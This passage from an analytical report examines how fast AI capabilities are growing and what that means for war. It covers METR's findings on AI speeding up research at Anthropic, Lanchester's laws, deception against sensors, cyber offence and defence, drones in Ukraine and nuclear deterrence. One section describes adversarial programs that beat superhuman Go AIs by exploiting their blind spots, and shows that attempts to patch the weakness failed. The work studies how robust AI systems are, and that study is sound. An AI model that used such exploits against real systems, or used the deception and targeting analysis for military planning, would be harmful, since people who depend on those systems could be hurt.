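Ability rises by the same amount in each row, but the gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3 on the easy problem and grow from 3 to 23 on the hard one. Steady progress on the index could therefore bring an army shrinking benefits if AI can already mostly solve its problems, and growing benefits if those problems are still too hard.

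### Has progress sped up?

In the same April 2026 report, Epoch tested for acceleration on four measures: its main index, the mathematics index, METR's measure of task length and a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2. A curve that fits past data well may predict badly, so Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results. The main comparison covered the following six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date.

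Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so we cannot tell from the data whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The timing is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024.

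A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best, so they showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

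### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation, tests how well AI models can work on their own. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Length means how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. According to Globaia, the longest time horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. Since 2023 it has doubled every 129 days, or increased about sevenfold each year.

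METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks can't support them, so it can no longer measure the best models reliably. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. This difficulty makes a slowdown or an acceleration harder to detect, but it is not a sign that the best models have stopped improving.

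A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for many military purposes. Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong at any moment during a task. If it completes 17-hour tasks half the time, it will complete 5.5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and tasks of about 15 minutes 99 per cent of the time. Real failures don't follow such a simple rule, but an army that needs near-certainty would get much less from the model than the 17-hour figure suggests. Under this rule, the task length at every success rate grows equally fast, so the 15 minutes would also double every 129 days.

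### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, faster research could offset the diminishing returns to compute. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. It examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Globaia reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen about 29 a year since. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. The AI Futures Project,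 a forecasting group, calculated that, if so, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, but it may be too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the results from public models alone, and that the case for a sustained acceleration depends on the unreleased ones.

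Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when rapid progress would have appealed to investors. But its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, so its interests were mixed.

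Other evidence from inside Anthropic is consistent with a substantial speed-up. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, stressed that the eightfold rise in code merged at the company did not mean eight times as much research. But he argued that if the new code was as good as the old, standard economic models implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Globaia adds that by Anthropic's own measurements, Claude models led 26 per cent of the work of building new models in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. People still approved the results, and no part of the work was fully automatic.

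METR could not tell whether AI had given research a single boost or started a loop in which each better model speeds up work on the next. Progress would continue at about twice the old rate after a single boost and get faster still in a loop, so neither case looks like a slowdown.

### Do these gains carry over to war?

Mathematics and programming give a model checkable answers and millions of attempts to learn from. Anthropic reported in November that its newest model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing out every step so that a computer can check it. Progress has not flattened where answers can be checked by computer.

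War provides far fewer attempts to learn from. Suppose an air force wants to know whether a new tactic has raised its success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. A standard statistical test would need about 390 engagements with each tactic to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few campaigns provide that many comparable engagements before the enemy changes its methods. Peacetime provides even fewer, and exercises only approximate a real opponent.

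The results also tend to arrive late, and the enemy tries to falsify them. Commanders can misread even accurate reports, as the U-boat command did in 1943. Reinforcement learning can reinforce such errors because it strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded. If analysts mistake destroyed decoys for destroyed missile launchers, a model trained on their reports will get better at finding decoys.

Simulators can supply millions of practice attempts, and they work well where the physics is understood, as in flying an aircraft. They are much less reliable for predicting how an enemy commander will react or when troops will give up. A model can become very good at beating a simulated enemy by exploiting errors in the simulation.

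Much military work can still be checked quickly, such as finding flaws in software, scheduling repairs, translating documents and designing parts that engineers can test on a bench. AI's progress in programming should carry over well to these tasks, and least well to judging an enemy's intentions or choosing a campaign's objectives, where historians still disagree about the right answer decades later.

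Of Epoch's four measures, WeirdML V2 is probably the closest to battlefield conditions, since it allows few attempts and no outside help. It is still much easier than war, because a computer reliably scores every answer. Models improved on it at a steady rate, without accelerating, which suggests that AI may keep improving at military tasks that provide little feedback, but more slowly than the headline scores imply.

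Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on office tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index. Office work doesn't involve an enemy, so a model that struggles with it seems unlikely to do better as a staff officer. But the two top-scoring models were new that November, and one test cannot show how quickly models are closing the gap.

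Training on checkable problems may also teach general habits, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, that are useful in any work. The existing indexes cannot measure how much this happens, because they consist largely of problems with checkable answers.

### What continued progress depends on

Fourfold annual growth in compute becomes very expensive within a few years, because it amounts to about a thousandfold increase over five years. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to about $180 billion in five years. AI companies can afford such growth only while their revenue or their investors' confidence keeps rising. Revenue cannot continue to grow eightfold a year for long, since five years of it would turn $10 billion of sales into more than the world economy produces in a year. The companies would also need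 enough chips and the electricity to run them.

If compute stopped growing, better algorithms could still provide some progress. Ord cites estimates that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to a threefold annual increase in compute, out of a twelvefold increase in total. Because returns depend on the logarithm of these figures, progress would continue at about 44 per cent of its earlier pace. AI could in principle make up for most of the loss by speeding up research. If it doubled the speed at which researchers improved algorithms, the threefold increase would become ninefold, and progress would recover to about 88 per cent of its earlier pace.

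In practice it might make up for much less, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and economists have not established how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next 12 months. However, it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and thought it might be missing some. Ord forecasts a slowdown over the same period, so the results of 2027 should show who is closer to the truth.

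## If intelligence were abundant, what would still limit an army?

An army with unlimited intelligence could still run short of machines and of information about the enemy, because thinking alone supplies neither. In January 2026, Burdette and six colleagues at RAND examined how removing human brainpower as a bottleneck would affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advised the US military to find uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

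Two months earlier, Weisiger had asked what an army could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expected to make better decisions than people, and much faster. He thought its military advantages would be real but easy to overstate.

### Quantity against quality

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of very capable aircraft, on the theory that better technology would offset an enemy's numbers. AI weakens that theory by removing the pilot. A crewed fighter needs a cockpit, an ejection seat and life support, and its pilot needs years of training. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, RAND researchers expect autonomous aircraft to need none of this. Air forces could store them for years, as they do missiles, and test them occasionally. The researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times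 as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

In the main example, 300 advanced autonomous fighters meet 950 simpler ones. The simpler aircraft win, even though each advanced aircraft is nine times as effective as a simple one.

The result follows from the square law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. If *A* advanced aircraft fight *B* simple ones, then in each short interval every simple aircraft destroys a small fraction *k* of an opponent, and every advanced one destroys 9*k*. So *A* falls by *kB*, and *B* falls by 9*kA*.

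When a number changes by a small amount, its square changes by about twice the number times that amount. *B*² therefore falls by 2*B* × 9*kA*, which is 18*kAB*, and 9*A*² falls by 9 × 2*A* × *kB*, which is also 18*kAB*. Since both quantities always fall by the same amount, the gap between them never changes, and the side that starts with the larger quantity wins.

At the start, 9*A*² is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and *B*² is 950², or 902,500. The simple aircraft win, and about 304 of them survive, which is the square root of the difference, 92,500.

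| Advanced aircraft left | Simple aircraft left | Simple aircraft lost per advanced one destroyed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 950 | |
| 200 | 673 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 427 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 304 | 1.2 |

An advanced aircraft would destroy nine opponents for each loss only if the two sides had equal numbers. Here the larger force of simple aircraft always loses fewer than three for each one it destroys, because more of its aircraft are shooting and each enemy aircraft has more targets to deal with.

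This double benefit is why the law squares numbers but not quality. Doubling the quality of a force is worth only as much as increasing its numbers by 41 per cent, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. A tenfold improvement in quality is worth as much as having 3.2 times as many units, an elasticity of 0.5.

Cost strengthens the case for numbers. If the 4.7-fold price difference applied here, the 950 simple aircraft would cost about a third less than the 300 advanced ones. For the same money, a government could buy 1,410 simple aircraft, and each advanced one would have to be about 22 times as good (4.7 squared) for the two forces to be equal. The real price difference is probably smaller, since the RAND researchers compared a robotic aircraft with a crewed one.

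The ninefold figure comes from RAND's estimate that Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The researchers suggest that this is roughly the largest advantage one side can gain over a sophisticated opponent. In the Gulf War, however, the American-led coalition destroyed about a hundred Iraqi tanks for each one it lost. Iraq was not a sophisticated opponent in RAND's sense, but a country without the best AI might not be one either. Because the ninefold limit assumes that the two sides are already evenly matched, it cannot show that they will remain so once they have AI.

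Software also changes the choice between quantity and quality, because a better program costs almost nothing to copy. An air force can install it on 950 aircraft as easily as on 300. It must still choose between better hardware and more hardware, and that choice depends on factories, fuel, munitions and range. Range matters because an aircraft that can't reach the battle adds neither numbers nor quality to the force in Lanchester's equation.

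### Does the square law describe real battles?

The law assumes that every aircraft can attack any enemy aircraft throughout the battle and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one. It also assumes that each aircraft destroys opponents at a constant rate and that neither side retreats or receives reinforcements.

Small departures from these assumptions can reverse the result. The advanced aircraft would win if they shot down 60 of the 950 simple aircraft before the rest came within range, because 890² is 792,100, which is less than 9 × 300², or 810,000. If the two sides had to fight in a series of one-against-one duels, the advanced aircraft would keep their nine-to-one advantage throughout, and it would take 2,700 simple aircraft to match 300 of them. This is Lanchester's *linear law*, under which doubling quality is worth as much as doubling the number of units.

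Missile combat follows yet another pattern, in which each missile scores a hit only if it exceeds the number the defender can stop. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, described this in his salvo equations, which treat missile combat as an exchange of volleys. If a ship can stop 20 missiles at a time, a volley of 20 scores no hits and a volley of 30 scores ten. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) uses both these equations and Lanchester's laws to support its argument for large numbers of cheap weapons.

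Historical tests of the square law have given mixed results. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that it closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but he couldn't test its predictions for Japanese losses because he had no daily figures for them. Lucas and Turkes (2004) fitted several versions of the law to daily data from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fitted well or consistently did better than the others. These were land battles with plenty of cover, so they are a weak test of the law for aircraft in open sky. They do make 41 per cent look more like an illustration than a planning figure, though the general point that numbers can beat quality needs much less precision.

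### Hiding against finding

American officers have long predicted that sensors would expose the whole battlefield. In the 1990s, one expected that forces would soon be able to target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth", according to *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019). Geist and Blumenthal argued that AI might help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. The hider has complete data on its own forces and how they look to radar and cameras, while the finder has to work from partial data, some of which the hider has falsified.

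Geist and Blumenthal imagined "fog of war machines", automated systems for planning deception, and the RAND report, which Geist co-wrote, developed the idea further. Such a system would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and real troop movements, and would sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. The Allies did some of this in 1944, when they persuaded Germany to expect the invasion of France near Calais instead of in Normandy. Deception has usually been haphazard, and its successes often depended on talented amateurs, but AI could make it routine.

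Suppose an army hides 10 missile launchers among 90 decoys that look identical to every available sensor. However well the enemy reasons, it can only guess which are real, because it has no information that distinguishes launchers from decoys. Each guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right.

If the decoys are imperfect, the finder can do much better. A sensor that classifies 90 per cent of objects correctly will flag nine of the ten launchers and nine of the 90 decoys, so half of the flagged objects are real. A second, independent sensor of the same quality would leave about eight launchers and one decoy. But if the hider then deploys 900 decoys, nine of them will pass both tests, and again only about half of the remaining objects will be real. In an article that China's *Global Times* published in translation, Burdette (2026) concluded that the contest would depend less on who had more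 advanced sensors than on who made better use of scale in both sensing and deception.

A second sensor helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A decoy with the right shape might fool two cameras, but fooling both a camera and a heat sensor would be harder. Good decoys also cost money, and an army has to move and power them convincingly. Geist and Blumenthal note that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless.

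Evidence about fooling AI is mixed. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) describes US Marines who took only a day to learn how to sneak past a system trained to detect people. But that was a narrow detector, and a general-purpose model might well flag a moving box as suspicious. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), found that many of the more technical methods of hiding objects from AI are impractical because the attacker has to know a great deal about the system. Simpler methods were often cheaper and more effective. The study also found that combining several kinds of sensor reduced the risk further, which favours the side doing the searching.

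### Is the finder's problem too hard to compute?

*Information fusion* combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Suppose a satellite and a radar each report 20 vehicles, and an analyst must work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them, but a standard algorithm can find the best pairing in a fraction of a second. With three or more sensors, the general problem becomes *NP-hard*. Computer scientists know of no method that quickly finds the best answer to every large problem of this kind, and most believe none exists.

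According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers concluded that a clever hider could exploit this difficulty with cheap decoys and confuse a much richer finder. For example, Geist and Blumenthal write that practical systems use approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers, and a hider who knew the systems' weaknesses could arrange its forces to trigger those errors.

NP-hardness proves little about war, however. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, it concerns methods that have to solve every possible instance of a problem. Finding the shortest tour of many cities is also NP-hard, yet by 2006 researchers had found the exact shortest route through 85,900 stops. Large instances are often solvable because they have helpful structure, such as clusters of nearby cities. An army also seldom needs the perfect answer. If the best possible fusion locates 95 out of 100 tanks and a quick approximation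 locates 93, the difficulty of finding the best answer matters little.

Unlike a map of cities, a hider wants the problem to be difficult. To make it so, the hider would need to know roughly how the finder's software works and have enough decoys to exploit that knowledge. Real vehicles also have to stay near roads, fuel and the places they are defending, which gives the finder clues. The argument from missing information is much stronger than the one from computation, because it would hold even if someone discovered a fast algorithm for every NP-hard problem.

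### Central against dispersed command

The RAND researchers think that even with abundant intelligence, armies will keep *mission command*, in which senior commanders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect a single AI general to direct every unit, or swarms of machines to operate without a general. If a platoon knows that the bridge ahead has collapsed and headquarters knows that reinforcements are an hour away, making both more intelligent does not tell either what the other knows.

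Communication could close that gap, but the enemy will try to jam or intercept it, and transmitting can reveal a unit's position. Some information also goes out of date too quickly to be worth sending. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves a kilometre in a minute, so a headquarters that receives its position a minute late will aim at the wrong place.

AI would still change the balance between central and local command. In his *Global Times* article, Burdette expected a more centralised "hive mind" through which a commander could control more units in finer detail. Local units would improve too. Mission command has always depended on junior officers with good judgement, who take years to train. An army could instead give every unit a copy of the same capable model, so a unit cut off from headquarters would decide much as headquarters would have with the same facts. This would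 make dispersed command easier for armies that lack good junior officers, but every unit would share any flaw in the model's judgement.

### Cyber offence against defence

Physical bottlenecks matter least in cyber operations, which need computers and connections but no shells or aircraft. Most of the work is thinking, so the limits on tanks and factories are a poor guide to this kind of conflict.

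Attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. The RAND researchers think AI could eventually reverse this by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws. The table shows an attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw if it finds each one independently with the probability at the top of the column.

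| Flaws in the system | 5% chance of finding each | 20% chance of finding each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |

A defender gains little from removing the first 50 flaws and a great deal from removing most of the last 50. Because fixes help more as fewer flaws remain, AI could help attackers more than defenders for a time, as attackers get better at finding flaws while defenders still have many to remove. Burdette also expects stronger defences in the long run, but thinks attackers will still be able to get in for now.

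The leading models of 2026 are already good at finding flaws, and Grossman and Goldman report that smaller models found some of the same ones, which suggests that many attackers and defenders will have this ability. After finding a flaw, defenders still have to test the repair and install it on equipment that may be decades old or in constant use. AI can write the repair in minutes, but a hospital or a warship may not be able to restart its systems for weeks. AI systems that guard a network also create a new weakness, because an attacker who takes control of one may gain access to everything it protects.

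Weisiger accepts that AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyber operations, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have been damaging, but none has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. Humans carried out those attacks, so the attacks are weak evidence of what much more capable attackers could do.

His second point is that AGI would have no reliable way to reach systems that their owners have disconnected from outside networks. Isolation can fail, as it did more than 15 years ago when the Stuxnet worm reached isolated equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a removable drive. But an attack that depends on someone carrying a drive into a building is slow and hard to repeat against thousands of targets at once. Isolation also has a drawback for the owner, since a weapon that can't receive outside data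 can't make much use of an AI at headquarters.

### Can superior intelligence outguess an opponent?

Weisiger argues that armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence will lose a significant share of the time. In a simple game, for example, an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and a defender has one reserve to place. The attack succeeds only where the reserve is absent. If the defender decides by secretly tossing a coin, the attack succeeds half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. *The Power of Intelligence* says tasks like this have a "low ceiling", meaning that even a superintelligence could not be very good at them.

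The 50 per cent limit depends on the defender choosing at random. If the defender puts the reserve in the north 70 per cent of the time, an attacker who notices will strike in the south and win 70 per cent of the time. Real generals are far from random, because they share habits and training, and the road network may leave them only one sensible place for a reserve. An AI that had studied thousands of their past decisions might often predict the next one.

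Randomness limits how much an attacker can gain by outguessing the defender, but intelligence could also help the attacker fight better, and randomness does not limit that gain. Suppose better coordination lets the attack succeed 40 per cent of the time even where the reserve is waiting. The success rate against a perfectly random defender then rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

Poker is a useful test because good players deliberately randomise their play. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. It won an average of only about $15 a hand, while the compulsory opening bets were $50 and $100. It lost many individual hands but was almost certain to come out ahead over 120,000.

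The same arithmetic applies to war. An army with a 55 per cent chance of winning each engagement has about an 82 per cent chance of winning most of 100 independent engagements, and better than a 99 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000. Intelligence may therefore bring more dependable gains in thousands of small fights than in one great battle. Weisiger cites the German invasion of France in 1940 as a great gamble. Germany deceived its opponents about where the main attack would come, but its army could have been cut off if they had seen through the deception sooner. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky.

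### The evidence from Go

Weisiger also expected a military AGI to have blind spots that enemies could find, partly because the AI of 2025 combined impressive abilities with basic mistakes. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those mistakes are now weak evidence. Research on the board game Go is stronger evidence, because it involved programs already much better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. Letting KataGo search longer before each move reduced its losses but did not prevent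 them. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher on the project and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tried three ways to fix the weakness, including repeatedly training the program against new attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

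Even in Go, a program that was very strong on average had a serious weakness. Go should have been an easy game in which to build a reliable program, because its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A military AI could well have serious weaknesses too. If thousands of machines run the same model, an enemy who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them.

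However, the researchers could play against KataGo as often as they liked, and their program could query KataGo's network during training. A wartime enemy would have much less access unless it had stolen the model or both sides had built on the same public one. KataGo was also a narrow program that nobody could warn about rings of stones, whereas people can warn a general-purpose model or retrain it between battles. An enemy that finds a blind spot may win a few sudden victories, but their value will depend on how much it can gain before the other side fixes the fault.

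### Prepared defences and lost machines

Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". He means a dispersed defence in depth, as in Biddle's modern system. An AGI with a perfect simulation might find the route with the fewest casualties, but the attacker would still suffer heavy losses. Taking 5,000 casualties instead of 15,000 would be a large improvement, but the attack might still not be worthwhile. AI would also help the defender, and Weisiger expects well-supplied positions with advanced AI to become even harder to take.

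He is less sure that defences could withstand the speed of AGI. Swarms of drones might overwhelm them, and constant surveillance might leave nothing hidden. But any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the enemy's main target, and firepower in a war between major powers is so heavy that no system would survive long on the battlefield. The rate at which factories could replace lost machines would then limit the army.

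If an army receives 500 drones a day and loses 5 per cent of its drones every day, its force settles at 10,000, because at that size it loses 500 a day. Doubling production would double the force to 20,000, and so would software that halved the loss rate, perhaps by choosing safer routes. Intelligence can therefore substitute for some production, and Weisiger understates this. But the largest gains would require loss rates close to zero, and the enemy would be working to raise them again.

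### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons could still threaten an opponent that had far better AI. Weisiger argues that no rational government would attempt a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, easier to launch than to stop, and able to do intolerable damage even if only one survives.

Others worry that the first of these conditions is disappearing. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, warned that ubiquitous sensors combined with large-scale data analysis could reliably reveal even mobile missiles and submarines, according to *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book by Geist.

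An attacker would need very high reliability. If it had a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing several cities. But the chances might not be independent. A breakthrough in detecting submarines could expose the whole fleet, or a hidden flaw in the method could save it. The attacker could not test its method on the entire fleet beforehand, so much of its uncertainty would remain however good its AI was.

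The danger can grow even if a government isn't certain it could disarm its rival, because the rival may fear a strike that nobody is planning. Geist and Blumenthal similarly predicted that better deception would make states more nervous, because neither side could tell what the other was hiding and even honest attempts to build trust might look like tricks.

### From victory to control

Weisiger argues that even after a crushing victory with conventional weapons, the winner would still have to get people to obey. He doubts that any AI-written message, however well written, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. If people believed that an enemy's AI was behind every appeal for cooperation, they might resist harder, and even genuine offers would lose credibility. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with non-nuclear countries.

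Weisiger says more about persuasion than about coercion. An occupying power has traditionally needed large numbers of soldiers, informers and clerks to watch a population. AI could do much of the watching by reading messages, recognising faces and tracking movements, which would make a harsh occupation cheaper. The occupier would still need people or machines on the ground to make arrests, guard prisoners and keep food and water moving. A government that wanted the population's consent would gain little from better surveillance.

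## What have the wars in Ukraine and Iran shown?

In Ukraine, AI appears to have made cheap drones several times more likely to hit when the enemy is jamming them. In the Iran war, it helped American planners choose targets quickly, but the bombing did not achieve its political aims. Cheap drones mattered a great deal in both wars, but most of them use little AI, so it is easy to misread what the wars show about AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some commentators called the Iran conflict the "first AI war", while others focused on Iran's cheap drones. These claims are about different technologies used by opposing sides.

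### Drones, jammers and nets

In 2022 Ukrainians began fixing explosives to racing drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera view and flies it into the target, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, put its range at roughly six times that of the most advanced antitank weapon. Russia copied the idea in time to use it against Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023.

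The drone's weak point is its radio link to the pilot. A jammer fills the drone's frequencies with noise, and its advantage is greatest at the end of the flight, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a tank carrying an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal reaches it 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's.

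*Terminal guidance* lets a drone lock on to an image of its target and finish the attack without its pilot. Scharre (2026) writes in Foreign Affairs that many Ukrainian drones can cover the last several hundred metres this way. *Fibre-optic control* replaces radio with a thin glass cable, many kilometres long, that the drone unwinds as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed, but the reel is heavy and the cable can snag. Nets can stop both kinds of drone, and the two armies have hung them over trenches, vehicles and eventually whole stretches of road.

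| Move | First seen at the front | Common |
|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drones | 2022 (Ukraine) | Summer 2023, on both sides |
| Jammers aimed at FPV drones | By early 2023 | Late 2023 |
| Terminal guidance on FPV drones | Around the start of 2024 | 2025 |
| Fibre-optic control | Spring 2024 (Russia) | Autumn 2024 (Russia), 2025 (Ukraine) |
| Nets over whole roads | Early 2025 | Later in 2025 |

These dates are approximate, because neither army publishes them and a device often appears months before it affects the fighting. Most of the gaps are six to eighteen months, about the same as in the contest between Allied radar and German detectors in the 1940s. The drone war's often-cited cycle of weeks applies to new frequencies, antennas and software, but entirely new kinds of guidance have taken much longer to spread.

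Some counters to drones are simple. *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2026) describes a Ukrainian warning network of mobile phones and microphones on six-foot poles, which picks up the sound of approaching drones so that gunners know where to look.

### The Excalibur shell

The best-known example of a weapon losing its effect in Ukraine is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS and does not use AI. Daniel Patt, who co-wrote *Treat AI As Intelligence — Not Technology*, told Congress in 2024 that 70 per cent of Excalibur shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, only 6 per cent did.

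A battery needs an average of 1.4 shells for each hit at a 70 per cent hit rate, and about 17 at 6 per cent. Each shell costs around $100,000, so the cost of a hit rose from roughly $140,000 to $1.7 million. The shell was as well made as before, but Ukraine could no longer afford to use it for most targets.

The speed of the fall is less certain than its size. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that confidential Ukrainian assessments also put the success rate below 10 per cent, but described a decline over months. Either way, it took much less time than the year Germany needed to field an adequate detector for centimetre radar. Russia already had powerful jammers, and GPS signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, so Russia only had to adjust existing equipment.

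Image guidance is harder to defeat by jamming, because the drone carries a picture of its target and needs no outside signal. An enemy can still use smoke, decoys, camouflage or nets, but these take effort to set up at every place worth protecting, whereas a single jammer can cover a wide area.

### How much does AI add to a drone?

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach and hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A crew that had needed eight or nine drones for each target might need only one or two.

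At the middle of each range, guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, so one guided drone scores as many hits on average as five unguided ones. An army could therefore pay up to five times as much for each drone without raising its cost per hit. A small camera and processor cost far less than that, which makes this one of the clearest cases of AI multiplying the value of a cheap physical input. Even perfect guidance, however, could raise the rate only from 75 to 100 per cent, a further gain of a third. After that, the army would need more drones, bigger warheads or better information about where the enemy is.

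The fivefold figure is probably too high for what AI adds overall. It did not come from a controlled trial, and commanders may give the guided drones to their best crews or send them against easier targets. A hit also does not always destroy the target. Most importantly, Ukraine could also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which are steered through a cable. If one of these would have hit 60 per cent of the time in the same place, AI guidance improved on the best alternative by only a quarter. AI guidance would still be useful where the cable is too short, and it would let one operator manage several drones because each needs less steering.

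AI-guided drones were also a small part of the war when Bondar was writing. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone funded by Eric Schmidt that can carry out the final stage of an attack autonomously. It had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025 and has flown thousands more since. By Scharre's figure, Ukraine now makes about four million drones a year, or about 11,000 a day, so those first 1,000 flights equal less than a tenth of one day's production. Most of what drones have done in Ukraine therefore provides little evidence about AI.

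### The Lancet

Ruzic's main evidence comes from the Russian side. The Lancet is a *loitering munition*, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Each drone cost $30,000 to $35,000, and the targets included howitzers, radars and air-defence launchers, which can cost several million dollars. Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent of the strikes hit.

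That percentage deserves little trust because it comes from one of the combatants and the public record of strikes relies heavily on video. CNAS warned that almost all drone videos from this war show successes, and that nobody knows how many failures went unpublished.

However, Ruzic's argument about cost holds even if the true hit rate is much lower. At 77.7 per cent, $35,000 Lancets cost about $45,000 per hit. At a quarter of that rate, they would cost about $180,000 per hit, still far less than a radar worth several million. These figures exclude the reconnaissance drone that finds the target and the crews of both aircraft, but including them would probably not change the conclusion for such expensive targets.

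Unlike Excalibur, the Lancet has stayed useful. In January 2026 one destroyed a Gepard, a German vehicle built to shoot down aircraft. Ruzic credits quick upgrades. When operators complained about range, warheads or communications, the manufacturer's engineers responded within weeks. The latest export version flies for 50 minutes, twice as long as its predecessor.

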